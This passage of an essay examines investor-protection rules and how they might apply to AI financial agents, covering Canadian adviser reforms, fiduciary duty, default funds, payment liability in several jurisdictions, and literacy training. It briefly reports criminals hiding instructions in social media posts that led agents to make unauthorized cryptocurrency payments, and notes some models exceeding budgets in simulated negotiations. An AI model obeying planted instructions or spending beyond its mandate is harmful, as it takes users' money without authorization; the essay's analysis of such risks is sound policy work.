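According to *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2023), the new rules required firms to employ a compliance officer, hold a minimum amount of capital, report their finances every month and insure themselves against dishonest staff. Advisers had to record each client's goals and tolerance for risk, update the record every year and recommend suitable investments. The association inspected every firm once every three years.

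A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the rules with everything else that happened to investors in those years. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in the provinces without the rules:

effect = (after − before, with the rules) − (after − before, without them).

The new rules reduced the share of households with an adviser by an estimated 3 percentage points, as mentioned earlier. That estimate comes from a survey of more than 30,000 households and compares the change under the new rules with the change elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a fall from 35% to 33% under the new rules and a rise from 35% to 36% elsewhere would give the same result. Fund ownership also fell, and the average household held 1.7 percentage points less of its savings in stocks and put the difference into cash and bonds.

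Quebec has most of the population of the five provinces without the rules, so something specific to Quebec could explain the gap. This is less likely because the two groups of provinces began to diverge only after the rules took effect. The use of bank advisers, whom the rules did not cover, and direct ownership of stocks also barely changed.

Most people who already had advisers kept them. The decline came from households that would otherwise have found an adviser. It mattered most for households with below-median savings, whose fund ownership fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point among the rest.

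The reason may be that supervision makes small accounts unprofitable. Suppose it costs a firm C$200 a year per client and the firm earns 2.5% of each client's savings. The firm then loses money on any account smaller than C$8,000. Before the reform, half of the new clients at two large dealers had less than C$6,700. Afterwards, new clients' accounts were half to two-thirds larger, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and the clients were almost seven years older. They paid a lower percentage in fees but more in dollars. The lower percentage counts against the theory that the rules merely shielded the surviving advisers from competition.

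In the estimates that allow for household characteristics, stock market participation fell by 1.4 percentage points and the use of advisers by 3.2 points. If the rules affected investments only through the loss of advisers, having an adviser would have raised the chance of owning stocks by 1.4/3.2, or about 44 percentage points, for the households that went without one. The margin of error is very wide, from about 2 to 86 points.

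Linnainmaa and colleagues don't say whether the rules left households better or worse off, because they had no data on how much fraud or bad advice the rules prevented. But the advice that people missed was not very good. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, clients of the same two dealers trailed comparable passive investments by about 3% a year. If those investments beat cash by 5% a year, the clients beat it by only 2%, or C$134 a year on C$6,700. Someone left in cash gave up that amount but also avoided the investment risk. A cheap index fund would have earned her C$335 a year more than cash.

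That study's records run to 2013, long after the rules took effect, so supervision evidently didn't end the advisers' belief in expensive funds. An adviser could record a client's goals, deal with her honestly and still recommend the expensive funds he bought for himself.

### A duty to put the client first

Some American advisers have a stricter obligation, called a fiduciary duty, to put the client's interests ahead of their own. In 2016, the Department of Labor issued a rule meant to strengthen this duty for advisers and brokers who served retirement savers.

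Economists have worried that such duties reduce the supply of advice. Inderst and Ottaviani pointed out in 2009 that the people who advise customers are often the ones who find them. If stricter rules make each recommendation less profitable, a firm has less reason to look for customers, including some who would have benefited.

The American evidence is more encouraging than the Canadian. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, and a separate study by Egan, Ge and Tang examined sales of annuities, contracts that turn savings into income. According to Linnainmaa and colleagues, both teams recognized the trade-off between better protection and fewer sales, but concluded from economic models fitted to the market that tighter oversight would reduce sales only modestly.

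One possible reason is that a fiduciary duty mainly restricts what an adviser may recommend, while the Canadian rules also added costs that were about the same for small and large accounts. Annuity buyers also tend to have substantial savings, so firms have less reason to turn them away. The American results are therefore weak evidence of how a fiduciary duty would affect a household with $2,000.

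A fiduciary duty, like the Canadian rules, does not stop an adviser who sincerely believes in an expensive fund from recommending it.

### Savers who choose nothing

A default applies to people who make no choice, and it can reach those whom advisers turn away. Target-date funds spread through American workplace pensions largely as defaults. A 2006 law encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically unless they opted out, and the Department of Labor then listed target-date funds among the investments employers could use for workers who didn't pick their own.

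A worker whose employer enrolls her in such a fund has delegated her investments without deciding to. Her financial literacy, trust and confidence affect only whether she opts out. Surveys of who hires an adviser therefore provide little information about her, and she might never have hired one.

Defaults also make checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check cost Tom more than it was worth to him. Now suppose that N people like Tom share one default fund, and that a professional can check it for all of them. The check is worth making if

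p × q × L × N > c.

If each person again has a 10% chance of losing $600, the professional would recognize the mistake nine times in ten, and N is 10,000, then the check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $600 × 10,000 = $540,000. That would be enough for an employer to pay for a very thorough review, and Tom would benefit without knowing it had happened.

A bad default is expensive for the same reason. In Oregon, a default money market fund kept many employees out of stocks. The benefit also depends on everyone having the same product, because a reviewer has far more to check when an AI agent chooses a different fund for each user.

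Agents also come with default settings. Quick and colleagues warn that constant privacy notices and consent requests lead many people to accept default settings without understanding what they have authorized. They also cite research suggesting that people overestimate how much oversight they retain online.

Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, criticizes the defaults on major agent platforms. By Nama's account, users typically grant access to email or financial accounts with a single "Allow" button, can't easily see the log, and learn about irreversible actions only afterwards. This isn't true of all financial agents, since Robinhood's agent needs approval for each trade unless the customer turns that requirement off. But Nama is right to treat such settings as decisions about who will supervise an agent.

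If a bank switched on an agent for all its customers by default, the survey findings on age might no longer hold, because users would include older people who would never have asked for an agent. The bank could also protect customers who never open the settings by starting everyone with a low spending limit and a day's delay before any transfer it can't reverse.

### Who pays for a wrong payment

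The law already protects people who don't look for fraud until it shows up on a statement. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorized credit card charges, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does the same for electronic transfers from bank accounts. But Quick and colleagues explain that both laws generally exclude payments by someone the consumer has authorized to use the card. If a woman lends her nephew a card for groceries and he buys a television, she has to recover the money from him.

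An AI agent might be treated like a person whom the user authorized to act for her. Many of the people Quick and colleagues interviewed for their September 2025 report thought it should be, if the agent made a mistake without having been hacked. The user would then bear the loss unless she could recover it from the agent's provider, and some software companies disclaim liability in their license agreements.

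Merchants usually bear the loss when a customer disputes an online card payment, so they may block AI agents. One proposal would relieve merchants of this liability and require the agent's provider to tell users that they have fewer rights to dispute a purchase. The notice would protect only users who read and understood it.

A user whose agent chooses to pay in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, could lose protection she would have had with her debit card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards, but it is unsettled whether it covers stablecoins, and the stablecoin law that Congress passed in 2025 did not resolve the question.

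In Britain, payment companies must refund unauthorized transactions unless they can prove gross negligence or intentional deception, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It is hard to decide what counts as unauthorized when an agent makes the payment. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month but doesn't approve the individual payments. The firm suggests that regulators might consider her initial permission separately from whether a later payment falls within it.

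Suppose a client wants groceries and her agent spends £95 on wine. It has bought the wrong thing, though it stayed within her spending limit. If it spends £140 on groceries, it has exceeded the limit. According to Freshfields (2026), British regulators have given no guidance on who pays even when an agent overspends. Some of the older models in the simulated car and home negotiations exceeded their budgets.

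The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March that it would consider whether payments made by agents need new or different rules (Payment Expert, 2026). In a consultation that closed on October 6, the UK government acknowledged that its payment regulations predate AI and asked whether their provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating. The government wants industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislating, according to Pinsent Masons.

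Britain's rules on bank transfer fraud are one possible model for protecting people who use agents. When a criminal tricks someone into sending a transfer, the victim's payment company must in most cases refund the money, up to £85,000, and the company that received it pays half of the refund. Freshfields suggests that regulators could treat fraudulent payments through agents the same way, but warns that the total cost could be large because agents can make so many payments so quickly. Refunds give users less reason to check, though many weren't checking anyway. Having to pay refunds also gives payment companies a reason to look for patterns of fraud across millions of accounts.

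European Union law also depends on consent, since the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer has consented to it. Ashurst adds that a company whose agent starts bank payments might need a license. The EU's AI Act may not settle matters soon, because the European Commission has proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Linklaters.

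None of these payment rules would help the saver whose agent moved her pension into a fund that charged 0.5% too much. She authorized the transfer, the money went to the intended fund, and spending limits don't cover a fund's yearly charge.

### A duty of care for some companies

Britain's Consumer Duty could cover that kind of harm. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to offer them fair value, whether or not a customer complains. If a bank's agent put the saver in the expensive fund, the bank might have to show why the fund was worth its price.

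Mills found that the duty works well while people still make the decisions, but will come under strain as agents start to act continuously. A single consent at the start may not be enough for thousands of small decisions, and a customer may lose money before she notices. Giving every customer an individual price also makes it harder to tell a helpful adjustment from overcharging.

The review recommends clarifying how the existing duty applies to AI. It also describes infrastructure in which an agent acts under a limited mandate that the user can revoke, and records what it had permission to do. The regulator would use its own AI to look for patterns across companies.

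A bigger gap is that the duty applies only to regulated firms. About 26% of people in the review's survey trusted general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realized they might have no formal way to get compensation. The saver could therefore get the same recommendation from her bank's agent and from a chatbot, but the duty would protect her only when she used the bank's agent.

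Mills recommended in July that the FCA examine within three to six months whether its rules should cover such assistants. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will do so and will probably also publish examples of good and poor practice.

### Teaching people to supervise agents

Another approach is to make clients better at checking. In July 2026, the OECD (2026) proposed a set of financial literacy competencies for people who use AI in their personal finances. Nama argues that existing AI literacy programs teach people to judge an AI's answers but not to supervise its actions, and lists six skills that a person who delegates to an agent would need:

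- understanding what authority she is giving the agent
- monitoring and restricting what it does
- knowing who is responsible if it causes harm
- recognizing that outsiders can manipulate it through the material it reads
- knowing when she is dealing with an agent and not a person
- trusting it neither too much nor too little.

Some of these skills look easier to teach than finance. A person can learn to set a spending limit or cancel an agent's access to her bank without knowing how inflation works. Others are much harder to teach. A short course could hardly teach households who is responsible when an agent exceeds its budget, because even lawyers can't yet say with confidence.

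Skill also helps only with faults a person can see. Nama describes attacks in which criminals hid instructions in public social media posts, and agents that read the posts made cryptocurrency payments their owners had not authorized. A user who knew about this kind of attack could have kept her agent away from her cryptocurrency, but she could not have watched for the instructions herself because she never saw the posts.

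The paper argues for such training but offers no data on whether it works. Evidence on human advisers gives some reason to doubt that it does, since many UniCredit customers who knew enough to check their advisers trusted them instead. Nama doesn't claim that education is enough, and also calls on engineers to build better defaults and clearer explanations into the agents.

### Protecting people without pricing them out

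The people least able to check an agent need protection that doesn't depend on their checking. The Canadian reform is a warning that such protection can leave them without help if it makes small accounts unprofitable. How far this applies to AI agents depends on what the rules cost and whether that cost rises with each additional customer.

Much of the cost of supervising a human adviser recurs with every client, because someone has to fill in forms and review the account for each one. Testing an AI agent costs about the same however many people use it. A company with 2 million users that spends £4 million a year on testing spends £2 per user, so it has little reason to turn away someone with £300 in savings. But refunds and human help with complaints add costs for each customer, so a company might avoid people whose vague instructions lead to more mistakes, unless the rules require it to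 serve everyone on the same terms.

The Canadians mostly stayed in cash, but people whom a regulated company turns away can also ask a chatbot. Regulated firms told Mills that they can't give the kind of personalized recommendations that unregulated AI platforms already offer. Stricter rules for banks alone could push the least knowledgeable customers toward assistants that have no duty to them.

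Britain has begun to let regulated firms offer targeted support, which recommends pension and investment options to groups of people in similar circumstances. It is less tailored than individual advice, but it is cheaper and could reach many people who don't get any. Everyone in a group receives the same recommendation, so a reviewer can check it once for all of them.

The case for protection that doesn't rely on the client is therefore stronger for agents than it was for Canadian fund dealers, if most of the cost goes into testing the system and the rules also cover general-purpose assistants. Such protection would still favor large companies. The £4 million comes to £2 per user for a provider with 2 million users, but £200 per user for a start-up with 20,000. Many small dealers in Canada merged or closed because they couldn't afford to comply. If the same happened to AI providers, users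 would have fewer independent systems to ask for a second opinion.
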